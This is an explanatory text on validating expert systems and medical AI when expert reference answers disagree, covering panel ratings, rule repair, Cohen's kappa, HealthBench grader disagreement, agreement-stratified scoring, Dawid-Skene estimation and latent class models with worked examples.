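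Overall validity is an average, so it doesn't show which cases the system failed or whether the panel agreed. A system that scores 1 on nine routine headaches and 0 on a case of meningitis has an overall validity of 0.9, and so does a system that scores 0.9 on all ten. An overall validity of 0.5 might mean that the panel was split on every case, or that it unanimously approved half the answers and unanimously rejected the rest. O'Keefe and O'Leary call figures such as "90% correct" meaningless, because they depend on which cases the testers presented. Jantke and colleagues address part of the problem by suggesting that important cases get more weight, but someone then has to decide which cases are important.

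Knauf and colleagues later reported validity separately for different readers. Users get the overall average and a validity for each output, averaged over the cases where the system gave that output. If the system recommended penicillin in three cases with validities of 1, 0.8 and 0.3, that output has a validity of 0.7. Developers get a validity for each rule, averaged over the cases where the system used it. The scores for individual cases are used to repair the system.

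A separate score for penicillin recommendations shows a doctor how good those recommendations are, which the overall average doesn't. But it leaves out patients who should have had penicillin and for whom the system recommended something else. Scores for rules can also mislead, because a sound rule that often works together with a faulty one will be marked down for the faulty rule's errors.

### Repairing the rules

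The ratings cover the experts' answers as well as the system's, so they show where an expert gave a better one. For each rule that produces a final answer, Knauf and colleagues collect the test cases in which the system used it. They calculate the validity of every answer given to those cases, using the same formula as for the system's answers. If another answer scores higher than the rule, they call the rule "guilty" and change it.

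The group built a wine adviser for a later trial, and one of its rules recommends a young, tannic red with grilled pork. If the panel preferred the same fruity red in every grilled pork case, the repair procedure would replace the wine in the rule. If the panel preferred the fruity red only when the pork was cooked in an Asian style, the procedure would split the rule into one for Asian cooking and one for Western cooking. It derives the conditions for each new rule from the inputs that the cases in that group share.

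The repaired rules reproduce this panel's preferences, including any mistakes that all its members share. They will also do well on the cases that led to the repair, so a fair test of the new version needs different cases. A neural network has no separate rules to identify as faulty, so this step can't be applied to it, and neither can generating test cases from rules.

### The wine trial

In *Towards Modeling Human Expertise*, Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez (2005) tried the panel on the wine adviser. They needed experts who would work without pay, so they looked for a subject in which "the entertainment factor exceeds the workload factor". The adviser had 45 rules and chose among 24 kinds of wine based on the main course, how it was prepared and whether the style was Asian or Western. The first stage of case generation produced 145 test cases, and the second cut them to 42. Three experts worked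 through 28 cases in each of four sessions, so many cases came up more than once.

The trial mainly tested two ways to save experts' time. One was a store of the best-rated answers from earlier sessions, which the researchers mixed with the new answers for the panel to rate. The stored answers had to be rated again because knowledge may have changed and because, according to the 2004 paper, nobody would agree to be responsible for something they cannot control. In 24 of the 28 cases in the fourth session, the store supplied an answer that no other source had offered, and two of these answers received the highest rating. Earlier panels can evidently provide good answers that the current one misses, though this did not happen often in the trial.

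A software agent stood in for an absent expert by repeating what that expert had said before. In each of the last three sessions, the researchers compared one agent with its expert, who also took part. The agents gave the same response as their experts 43% of the time in the second session, 62% in the third and 60% in the fourth. In the fourth session, the agent proposed the same wine as its expert in only 8 of 28 cases.

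Part of the problem was that the agents treated an expert's latest choice as the only right one, when several wines may go well with a dish. But Knauf and colleagues also report that all three experts changed their minds on a remarkable number of cases. A panel's verdict on a system may therefore depend on when the panel meets as well as who is on it. Testers can measure how much timing matters by repeating some cases, unannounced, in a later session.

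*Towards Reducing Human Involvement in Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* (Knauf, Tsuruta and Gonzalez, 2005) describes the same trial and adds that it left out the repair step for lack of time, so the adviser never improved and repeated the same bad answers session after session. The bird trial had tested only case generation, so neither trial ran the complete cycle. Neither tested whether weighting experts by competence brings the panel's verdict closer to the truth, which is hard to check in a domain like wine.

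### Blinded panels for current medical AI

Researchers still use the middle of the procedure, in which people and a system solve the same cases and experts rate the answers blind. The comparison of CaBot's differential diagnoses with physicians' worked this way. The internists who rated the diagnoses also guessed the source of each one, a useful check on blinding that the MYCIN evaluation didn't report.

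The internists guessed right in 16 of 62 attempts, while tossing a coin would have given about 31 right guesses. If they had only two options and both were equally common, they did much worse than chance, which suggests that they could see a difference between the texts but drew the wrong conclusion from it. In that case the blinding may not have worked, and their ratings could reflect what they believed about the author. An internist who took CaBot's differential for a colleague's work may have judged it more kindly, or more harshly, than one with no opinion about who wrote it.

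When a system's answer is a number, experts do not have to rate it, because researchers can measure how far it is from the experts' own answers. *Artificial intelligence for chordee measurement in hypospadias surgery* (Baltrak and Deliaga, 2026) proposes such a test for programs that measure penile curvature from photographs taken during surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the urethra. Surgeons usually estimate the angle by eye. In the test, three paediatric urologists would each measure it on anonymised images, without seeing the program's result, the operating surgeon's estimate or each other's measurements. The median of their three measurements would serve as the reference standard, and the researchers would flag cases where the experts differed widely, for example by more than 10 degrees.

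The program and the operating surgeon would both be compared with that median, much as the same judges evaluated both MYCIN and the Stanford physicians. The developers would also have to freeze the program before the final test and keep all images of each patient in the same data split, so that the program could not train on one photograph of a boy and then be tested on another photograph of him.

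A curvature of about 30 degrees often changes the surgeon's plan, so Baltrak and Deliaga would report how often the program puts a patient on the wrong side of that line, as well as its average error. In an earlier study of 421 images from real operations, a program's measurements differed from the experts' by about 7.9 degrees on average. An error of that size makes little difference to a boy with a curvature of 10 degrees, but at 28 degrees it could lead to a different operation.

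## How much experts disagree, and what that does to a score

The eight MYCIN judges split evenly over one of the program's prescriptions. When that happens, a system's score on the case depends on which judges the testers happened to invite.

The simplest measure of disagreement is raw agreement, the share of cases on which two judges give the same answer. It flatters the judges when one answer is much more common than the others. Two doctors who each diagnosed a disease in a random 5% of patients would agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually answer "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

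κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if each judge gave each answer as often as they actually do, but ignored the case. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For example, interviewers in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* questioned 60 people twice, with the following results for social anxiety disorder.

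| | First interview: no | First interview: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Second interview: no | 44 | 8 |
| Second interview: yes | 4 | 4 |

The two interviews agreed for 48 of the 60 people, so Pₒ is 0.80. The first produced a diagnosis for 20% of them and the second for 13.3%. By chance, both would say yes for 0.20 × 0.133 = 2.7% and no for 0.80 × 0.867 = 69.3%, which makes Pₑ 0.72. Then

κ = (0.80 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) = 0.29

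For major depression, the interviews agreed for 54 people, or 90%, and kappa was 0.77. Raw agreement was only ten points lower for social anxiety, but most of it was that people did not have the disorder. With 60 people the estimates are rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the social anxiety kappa runs from −0.02 to 0.59.

### Biopsies and psychiatric interviews

A biopsy is often the reference standard for other tests, so disagreement about biopsies matters more than most. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 pathologists from eight US states each read 60 breast biopsies, one slide per case, from a set of 240. Three experienced breast pathologists set the reference diagnoses by reading every case separately and then discussing those on which they disagreed. The 115 participants matched the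 reference diagnosis in 75.3% of 6,900 readings, and the published counts give a kappa of about 0.66.

| Panel's diagnosis | Readings that matched | Less severe than the panel | More severe than the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | – | 13% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) | 48% | 35% | 17% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 13% | 3% |
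| Invasive cancer | 96% | 4% | – |

All three panelists agreed on 75% of the cases before discussing them. In 17 of the remaining cases, the panel settled on a different diagnosis from the one participants gave most often, but using the participants' choice instead hardly changed the results. Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that the panel's classifications predict what happens to patients any better than the participants' do. A reading that differs from the panel's is therefore not necessarily an error.

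The overall figure also depends on the mix of cases. Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases, and atypia made up 30% of their set but only 4 to 10% of breast biopsies in practice. According to The ASCO Post's *Some Diagnostic Variability in Interpreting Breast Biopsy Slides*, a later analysis estimated that a panel would confirm 92.3% of diagnoses based on a single slide, but only about 38% of atypia diagnoses, and would give more than half of those a less severe diagnosis. An AI system as good as these pathologists could therefore score 75% or 92%, depending on the cases tested.

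Pathologists had some idea of where they would disagree. They matched the panel in 81% of the readings they considered easy and 62% of those they considered difficult. Testers can collect these difficulty ratings cheaply, even when they can't afford a second expert for every case.

Psychiatrists have no slide to re-examine. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II*, by Regier, Narrow and colleagues (2013), reports tests of draft criteria for the fifth edition of American psychiatry's diagnostic manual. Two clinicians separately interviewed the same patient in their usual way and then completed a checklist of diagnostic criteria. Agreement (kappa) was 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder (which includes dementia), 0.67 for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 0.28 for major depression. It also varied between hospitals, from 0.13 to 0.42 for depression.

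Regier and colleagues think overlapping disorders explain much of this disagreement. One clinician may find that a patient meets the criteria for PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. The two then agree on PTSD and disagree on the other three. The criteria for depression had not changed since the previous edition, so unfamiliarity with them is unlikely to be the reason.

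Researchers disagree about what counts as good agreement. Regier and colleagues call a kappa from 0.40 to 0.59 "good" and one from 0.20 to 0.39 "questionable". *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter written before the results came out, objected that researchers elsewhere in medicine had called values of 0.39 to 0.43 "poor".

The kappa of 0.77 for depression in the DIA-X-5 study suggests that a standardised interview can greatly improve agreement. The comparison is loose, because the patients were different and the DIA-X-5 figure covers depression at any time in a person's life. Asking the same questions twice also makes it easier to repeat the same mistake.

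### What divides the physicians in HealthBench

AI developers now face the same problem when physicians grade a chatbot's replies. HealthBench is a medical test in which graders check AI replies against written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, each on whether a reply met one criterion. The judgments covered 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion, and physicians grading the same pair disagreed in 22.5% of them.

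The physicians answered "met" 77.0% of the time, so two of them would agree on about 65% of cases by chance. Nearly all cases (94.1%) had exactly two graders. Assuming that every case did gives a kappa of roughly 0.36, which is "questionable" on the DSM-5 scale.

Borgohain and Mariathas coded each judgment as 1 or 0 and used a statistical model to divide the variance among its sources. Much of the variance would lie between physicians if some were generally strict and others lenient, or between criteria if some were harder to meet.

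| Source | Share of the variance in judgments |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion the physician applied | 15.8% |
| Neither | 81.8% |

They attribute the remaining 81.8% of the variance to noise in the physicians' judgments, such as a physician reacting unusually to one particular reply. This share seems too high, because the model has no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences between replies that both graders noticed. For judgments of 0 or 1, the variance between two graders of the same case is half their rate of disagreement. Pairs of graders disagreed about 22% of the time, so disagreement accounts for about 0.11 of the total variance of 0.18, or about 60%. The other 20 points or so of the remainder are probably differences in quality on which the physicians agreed.

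Even 60% is a lot, and Borgohain and Mariathas could explain little of it. Leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. No two medical specialties differed significantly. Physicians seemed no more likely to agree within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the specialties were guesses based on which cases each physician had graded. A model given the full text of the conversation, reply and criterion predicted when physicians would disagree no better than chance.

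Missing information did make a difference. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had already labelled the kind of uncertainty in the conversation.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Cases that split the graders | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or ambiguous phrasing | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

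An odds ratio compares the odds of a split in one group with the odds in another. The odds were 0.28/0.72 = 0.39 with missing context and 0.132/0.868 = 0.15 with no uncertainty, so the odds ratio is about 2.55 (95% confidence interval 2.13 to 3.06). For medical ambiguity, the interval is 0.82 to 1.25, which is consistent with at most a small effect in either direction.

The result for ambiguity is surprising because the MYCIN judges disagreed so much about how to treat difficult infections. But the HealthBench physicians were judging whether a reply met a criterion, not choosing a treatment. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply states that the evidence is unclear. The finding therefore doesn't show that doctors agree on treatment when the evidence is unclear.

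Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that testers could reduce disagreement by filling gaps in the cases, but only slightly, because the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variance. That figure understates the possible gain. If better-written cases cut the 28.0% rate of splits to 13.2%, the overall rate in these cases would fall from about 19% to 13%, a drop of almost a third. This is a best case, because nobody tested the effect of adding the missing context, and the criteria may have differed along with the conversations. Criteria about seeking context divided physicians more than any other group of criteria, at 30.0%.

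Filling a gap in a case can also spoil the test. Real patients leave things out, and testers can't tell whether a system would ask about blood thinners if the case already mentions them. Testers should probably fill the gaps they left by accident and keep the ones the system is supposed to detect.

Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because a physician would not always grade the same case the same way twice. Jackson and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic Reproducibility*, asked pathologists to reread the same breast slides at least nine months later. Borgohain and Mariathas report that for atypia, the pathologists agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time. That is hardly better than the 48% who matched the panel in Elmore and colleagues' study. If HealthBench physicians are similar, better cases won't remove this inconsistency, but averaging more judgments per case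 would reduce its effect. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so we don't know how inconsistent each one is.

### The coin-toss model

Disagreement also limits the score a good expert can expect. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows this by treating each answer as the toss of a biased coin. The paper assumes that the reference standard for each case is the answer given by most of a panel, that another expert with similar training gives that answer with probability p, and that the cases are independent.

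Each case then adds 1 to the expert's score with probability p and 0 otherwise. Over N cases the expert can expect Np matches, so the expected accuracy is simply p. Its standard error, the typical distance between the actual and the expected accuracy, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

and the probability of at least r matches is the sum of the binomial probabilities from r to N:

P(at least r) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, for k = r, …, N

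C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases out of N. For 100 cases, the formulas give these results.

| Probability of matching the majority | Expected score | Standard error | Chance of 50 or more | Chance of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing between two answers) | 50 | 5.0 | 54% | Less than 1 in a billion |
| 0.6 | 60 | 4.9 | 98% | About 1 in 60,000 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 3.0 | Almost 100% | Over 99% |

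When p is 0.6, a score of 80 is four standard errors above the expert's expected score. That expected score is only ten points above a guesser's, compared with forty points when p is 0.9. So on contested cases, a system can score close to an expert without having much of the expert's skill. Small tests make this worse, because a guesser has a 5% chance of getting eight or more out of ten cases right.

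Measures other than accuracy can be low even when experts mostly agree. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 patients have a rare condition according to the panel, and that p is 0.9. Another expert finds 9 of the 10, but also diagnoses the condition in 99 of the 990 patients the panel considered healthy. Recall is 90%, but precision is 9/108, or 8%. The F1 score, which combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.15. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the condition was in the test.

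Elangovan and colleagues go too far when they say that expected accuracy is 60% at p = 0.6 for people and machines alike. That figure assumes someone who answers as a randomly chosen expert would, and a machine need not do that. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of film abnormal. A panel of five will then have a majority for "abnormal" 68% of the time. A sixth radiologist will match the panel's majority 54% of the time, but a program that calls every such film abnormal will match it 68% of the time. Elangovan and colleagues mention simulations in which models scored 67% where humans scored 57%, and they regard such differences as within the range of chance. Consistency alone could also produce them. A system can therefore exceed an expert's expected score without having seen anything in the films that the experts missed.

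### Chest X-rays sorted by agreement

Elangovan and colleagues tested the model on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists had supplied the reference standard. Three others had read the same films, so their readings could be compared with a majority that didn't include their own votes. The researchers asked three versions of Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 whether each film showed each of nine findings. They then sorted the films by how many of the five reference radiologists had agreed.

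The three further radiologists scored roughly as the model predicts, averaging 63% accuracy where the panel had split three to two and 95% where it was unanimous. The table compares them with Gemini 3 on two of the findings.

| Finding | Panel members who agreed | Films | Gemini 3, F1 | Radiologists, F1 | Gemini 3, accuracy | Radiologists, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3 of 5 | 142 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 63% | 66% |
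| | 4 of 5 | 196 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 72% | 79% |
| | 5 of 5 | 162 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 91% | 98% |
| | All films | 500 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 75% | 81% |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 3 of 5 | 50 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 62% | 67% |
| | 4 of 5 | 105 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 77% | 90% |
| | 5 of 5 | 345 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 72% | 98% |
| | All films | 500 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 72% | 93% |

For an enlarged heart, the pooled F1 scores are almost the same, 0.66 and 0.68, but on the unanimous films Gemini 3 scored half as high as the radiologists. A developer who published only the pooled F1 could say that Gemini 3 detects an enlarged heart as well as a radiologist.

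Only about six of the 162 unanimous films (3.7%) showed an enlarged heart, however, so a few different answers would change the F1 score a lot. The evidence for support devices is much stronger, with 345 unanimous films, nearly half of them positive. Gemini 3 was wrong on more than a quarter of the 345, while the radiologists were wrong on 2%, but the pooled scores had already shown this weakness. The X-rays are convincing evidence that contested films narrow the gap between good and bad readers' scores, but weaker evidence that pooling hides a poor system in practice.

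Testing on contested cases can also rank models in the wrong order. Gemini 2.5 appeared better than Gemini 3 on films that had split the panel three to two, while Gemini 3 did better on the unanimous films. Elangovan and colleagues found a similar pattern in about 200,000 mammograms, where the program's accuracy was 25 points below the human figure on contested cases and 42 points below it on unanimous ones. That comparison had no independent reader, so they drew the human answers at random from the labels that had produced the reference standard, which guaranteed the humans a perfect score on every unanimous case.

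They recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, with the number of cases and the share of positives in each group, and giving most weight to the groups where agreement is high. They consider this essential whenever the experts score poorly. For questions with two possible answers, they would not rely on any pooled score below 80%.

This requires more than two opinions per case. In the example where 60% of radiologists would call a film abnormal, two readers agree 52% of the time, so about half of these contested films would look unanimous. With five readers, only 9% would. HealthBench has two graders for most cases, so it can't separate clear cases from contested ones very well.

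Unanimous cases are also likely to be the easier ones, and a hospital may want the system specifically for the harder ones. Sorting cases by agreement doesn't help with errors the whole panel shares, either. In 2001, a question about giving peanuts to infants would probably have gone into the high-agreement group.

### Scoring a system against the spread of experts

Testers can keep contested cases in the test set, rather than set them apart, and check whether the system disagrees with experts more than experts disagree with each other. Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues did this with 360 written consultations in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025). Seven resident physicians and eight language models each gave three possible diagnoses for every consultation. They wrote the diagnoses in their own words, so another program decided whether two diagnoses meant the same thing.

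For any two participants, whether human or machine, let R be the share of consultations in which at least one of their diagnoses matched. The average form of the relative score is

relative recall = (average R between the system and each expert) / (average R between pairs of experts)

A value above 1 means the system agrees with the experts more than they agree with one another. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.16, GPT-4o 1.13 and Llama-405B 0.92. Kopanichuk and colleagues define relative precision in the same way, from the share of all possible pairs of diagnoses that match.

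Kopanichuk and colleagues also propose an "optimistic" form, which divides the system's agreement with its closest expert by the lowest agreement between any two experts. If the result is above 1, they consider the system worthy of a place among the experts. One expert who often disagrees with the others can make this threshold very easy to pass. Suppose that experts A and B agree on 80% of cases, but C agrees with each of them on only 30%. A system that agrees with A on 40%, B on 35% and C on 20% gets 0.40/0.30 = 1.33 and passes. Under the average form, it gets 0.32/0.47 = 0.68. They include a "hardness" setting that moves gradually from the optimistic form to the average one, but somebody has to choose its value.

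They prefer their scores to kappa, reasonably objecting that kappa uses only the first diagnosis on each list and counts closely related diagnoses as complete disagreement. They also complain that kappa couldn't distinguish DeepSeek-V3 from the physicians, because its values for model-physician pairs overlapped completely with those for pairs of physicians. But that overlap would also occur if the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agree with each other.

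Relative scores also depend on the program that matches diagnoses. It was right for 98% of test pairs, but about 9% of the pairs it labeled as matches were not matches. One of the paper's examples of a match pairs pelvic inflammatory disease, an infection of the reproductive organs, with interstitial cystitis, a bladder condition.

A more basic weakness is that the score rises when the experts agree less. A developer could improve a system's score without changing the system by recruiting experts who disagree more. The average form also rewards a system for always giving the most popular answer. The program that calls every contested film abnormal agrees with each radiologist 60% of the time, while the radiologists agree with each other 52% of the time. Its relative score is 0.60/0.52 = 1.15, about the same as DeepSeek-V3's, although it does not distinguish between the films in this group.

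In half of the consultations, a physician played a patient with a disease chosen in advance. One could have checked the diagnoses from those consultations against that disease, but the relative scores compare the models only with the seven physicians.

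## Combining judgements into a reference standard

Most tests score a system against a single answer per case, so when experts disagree, testers have to combine their answers into a reference standard, the best available answer for each case. The simplest method is a majority vote. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time.

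But a vote gives weak judges as much say as strong ones. If one doctor is right 95% of the time and two others only 60%, the majority is right 82% of the time, so the testers would do better to ask the first doctor alone.

Doctors often give a ranked list of possible diagnoses, so combining their judgements takes a more elaborate vote. *A deep learning system for differential diagnosis of skin diseases* (2019) relied on dermatologists' judgements because doctors rarely biopsy rashes. For each case, three dermatologists from a pool of 14 each listed up to three diagnoses, and a voting procedure merged the lists. The merged lists were more reproducible than individual dermatologists' lists (0.73 against 0.62), though not necessarily more accurate.

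### Adjudication

Experts can also try to settle their disagreements by discussion. In *Doctor's Orders* (Schweikhard, Kosanke and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists separately read the chest X-rays of 477 patients for seven abnormalities, such as pneumonia and fractures. Their readings matched for 274 patients (57.4%). They disagreed on the other 203 and re-read those X-rays together. These joint readings produced more than half of the abnormal findings (119 of 226) in the reference standard, which the researchers used to test a program.

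Discussion can bring out something that one reader overlooked, but it can also end with the junior reader giving way, and the final standard looks the same in both cases. One of these radiologists had over five years of experience and the other over 20. Testers can guard against such deference by keeping the original readings and recording who changed their mind.

Another option is to have a third reader decide when the first two disagree. For a yes-or-no question, if the third reader doesn't see the first two answers, the result is the same as a majority vote of three, but the third reader has fewer cases to read. If the first two readers are each independently right 80% of the time, they agree on 68% of cases, and the third reads only the other 32%. Elangovan and colleagues would treat the third reader's answer as one more opinion, because a different third reader might have decided the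 other way.

### Estimating how often each judge is wrong

Testers could give better judges more weight if they knew who the better judges were, but measuring that seems to require the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate both together. *DAiSEE* (2016), which used the method to label video clips of people who looked bored, confused or engaged, sets it out in four steps:

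1. Estimate the right label for each case from the judges' answers, for instance by majority vote.
2. Treat those labels as correct and work out each judge's error rates.
3. Re-estimate the labels, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The error rates form a table for each judge, which shows how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. A doctor who sees disease everywhere therefore gets a different correction from one who often misses it. In step 3, the probability that answer k is correct is

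P(k | answers) ∝ P(k) × C₁(k, a₁) × C₂(k, a₂) × …

where P(k) is how common k is among all cases, and Cᵣ(k, aᵣ) is the probability that judge r gives the answer aᵣ when k is correct. One then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

The three doctors are right 95%, 60% and 60% of the time. Suppose half of all patients have the disease, and only the first doctor diagnoses it in a particular patient. The product for "disease" is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and for "no disease" it is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The probability of disease is 0.076/0.085, or 89%, although the majority voted against it. If only 10% of patients have the disease, the same three answers give a probability of 48%.

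The multiplication is valid only if the judges' errors are independent given the right answer. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the model's key assumption and describes the model as simplified but very useful. When most of a panel shares a mistake, the model fails much as the competence weights of Jantke and colleagues do, by assigning a high error rate to the one member who is right.

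The method also needs enough judges. Two judges answering a yes-or-no question give three independent proportions, but there are five unknowns: how common "yes" is, and two error rates for each judge. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the method to just two language models classifying code comments. It took its starting values from 400 human-labelled comments and assumed in advance that the models were more often right than wrong. Without such outside information, the two models' answers could not have determined their error rates.

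Finally, one has to know who gave which answer, and published data often leave this out. SCIN, a public collection of patients' skin photographs, combines three dermatologists' diagnoses for each case into one list without showing who gave which. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) had to reconstruct each dermatologist's diagnoses. Only 78 of 318 suitable cases remained in the evaluation, and the dermatologists had been less confident about these than about the rest.

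### Keeping a probability instead of one label

When the calculation gives a 48% probability of disease, recording "no disease" discards most of the information in the panel's judgements. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023) instead keep the probabilities and score the system against them.

One study examined programs that choose among 419 skin conditions using three photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked possible conditions for each case. The usual method gives a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, and takes the condition with the most points as the right answer.

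Stutz and colleagues instead use a statistical model to turn the dermatologists' lists into many possible sets of probabilities for the conditions. A setting called reliability represents how much one trusts the dermatologists, and lower values make the sets vary more. A condition's certainty is the share of sets in which it is the most probable. A program's score on a case is the share of sets whose most probable condition is among the program's three suggestions.

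In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. If tied conditions share a rank, haemangioma gets 3.5 points and melanoma 3.33. Haemangioma is then treated as the right answer, and a program is not penalised for leaving out melanoma.

| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Its three suggestions | Atypical mole, haemangioma, ordinary mole | Haemangioma, ordinary mole, melanoma |
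| Scored against haemangioma alone | Correct | Correct |
| Scored against probabilities, first model | 70% | 100% |
| Scored against probabilities, second model | 52% | 99% |

The two models differ in how they turn rankings into probabilities. Both penalise program A for omitting the cancer, though by quite different amounts.

With a medium reliability setting, the most probable condition was far from certain in at least a quarter of cases. A program's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points depending on the set of probabilities used, which could easily decide a comparison between two programs. Programs typically scored higher against single labels than against the probabilities. When Stutz and colleagues required the programs' top two or three suggestions to match the two or three most probable conditions, scores fell sharply and the ranking of the four programs they tested changed.

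It was also uncertain whether a case was low, medium or high risk. Developers often report accuracy on high-risk cases separately, but here it was unclear which cases were high risk.

Stutz's *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2023) shows a related effect in programs that return a set of diagnoses meant to contain the right one with a stated probability. When the sets were calibrated on voted labels to reach 72% coverage, their coverage of the experts' own annotations fell short of that target by 10% on average.

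The main weakness is the reliability setting, because nobody knows its correct value and lower values reduce every program's score. Stutz and colleagues sensibly report results over a range of values, but a developer could report only a value that gives their program a high score. Their models also assume that the dermatologists judge independently, so a mistake shared by all six would have received a certainty close to 100%.

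### What errors in the reference do to a score

Whichever method testers use, some of the answers will be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The reference standard finds 80% of them (its sensitivity, also called recall) and correctly clears 95% of the other 900 (its specificity). Suppose testers then use this standard to evaluate a perfect system.

| | Reference: disease | Reference: no disease | Total |
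|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present, and system answers yes | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Disease absent, and system answers no | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The system matches the reference on 80 of the 125 reference positives, for an apparent sensitivity of 64%, and on 855 of the 875 reference negatives, for an apparent specificity of 97.7%. A system that copied all of the reference's labels, including the wrong ones, would score 100% on both.

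The low sensitivity comes mostly from the 45 healthy patients whom the reference labels as ill. The distortion depends on how common the disease is. If half of the patients had it, the same perfect system would appear to have a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 83%. Two hospitals with different disease rates could therefore test the same system against equally good panels, and one could conclude that it misses disease while the other concludes that it raises false alarms.

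Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, give the example of computer diagnosis, whose errors look more frequent than they are when testers assume that a physician's diagnosis is correct. Walter and Irwig, in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, likewise warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right. They also cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

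A recent physics test shows how this can happen to a system that is better than its reference. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with an answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. When Chandra and colleagues consulted the specialists, all but one of these apparent mistakes turned out to come from subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the solutions were corrected, Astra was found to have solved 49 of the 50 problems.

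When a wrong answer is too unlikely to be matched by chance, the effect of a faulty key is simple:

apparent accuracy = true accuracy × share of reference answers that are right

Chandra and colleagues do not say how many solutions were faulty. If five of the 50 had been, a system with Astra's true accuracy of 98% would have had an expected score of about 88%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 54%, would have dropped to about 49%. Errors in the reference lower the best system's score the most, and no system's expected score can exceed the share of reference answers that are right.

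The specialists could find their errors by redoing a calculation. A panel that has misread a skin photograph usually has no comparable check, so if a system is more accurate than the panel, some of its correct answers are likely to stay recorded as mistakes.

### Estimating accuracy without a correct reference

A latent class model treats the patient's true condition as unknown and estimates the error rates of all the tests together, without assuming that any of them is correct. Dawid and Skene's method is one example. Hui and Walter's version needs only two tests, provided both are used on two populations with different disease prevalence.

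Every patient falls into one of four groups: positive on both tests, on the first only, on the second only, or on neither. The four proportions add up to 1, so each population gives three independent proportions and two populations give six. There are also six unknowns: the sensitivity and specificity of each test, and the prevalence of the disease in each population.

Hui and Walter applied this to two tuberculosis tests, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test.

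| | Both positive | Mantoux only | Tine only | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Tuberculosis sanatorium | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these eight numbers, they estimated that the Mantoux test misses 3.4% of tuberculosis cases and the Tine test 3.1%, and that 2.7% of the first population and 71.7% of the second had the disease. In 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the two tests had missed similar shares, 3.0% and 3.3% respectively.

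The equations have a second solution in which the ill and the well are swapped, so one must assume that the tests are better than chance. One must also assume that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This is doubtful where a specialist clinic sees more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

The most important assumption is again that the two tests err independently. Hui and Walter consider this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. Their own example does not fit this description well, because both tests are skin tests and a patient whose skin does not react could test negative on both. The agreement with the cultures suggests that this had little effect on the results.

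The assumption is much harder to defend when one "test" is a physician and the other is an AI system that learned from similar physicians' diagnoses. If dermatologists tend to mistake a certain kind of melanoma for a mole, the system has learned to do so too.

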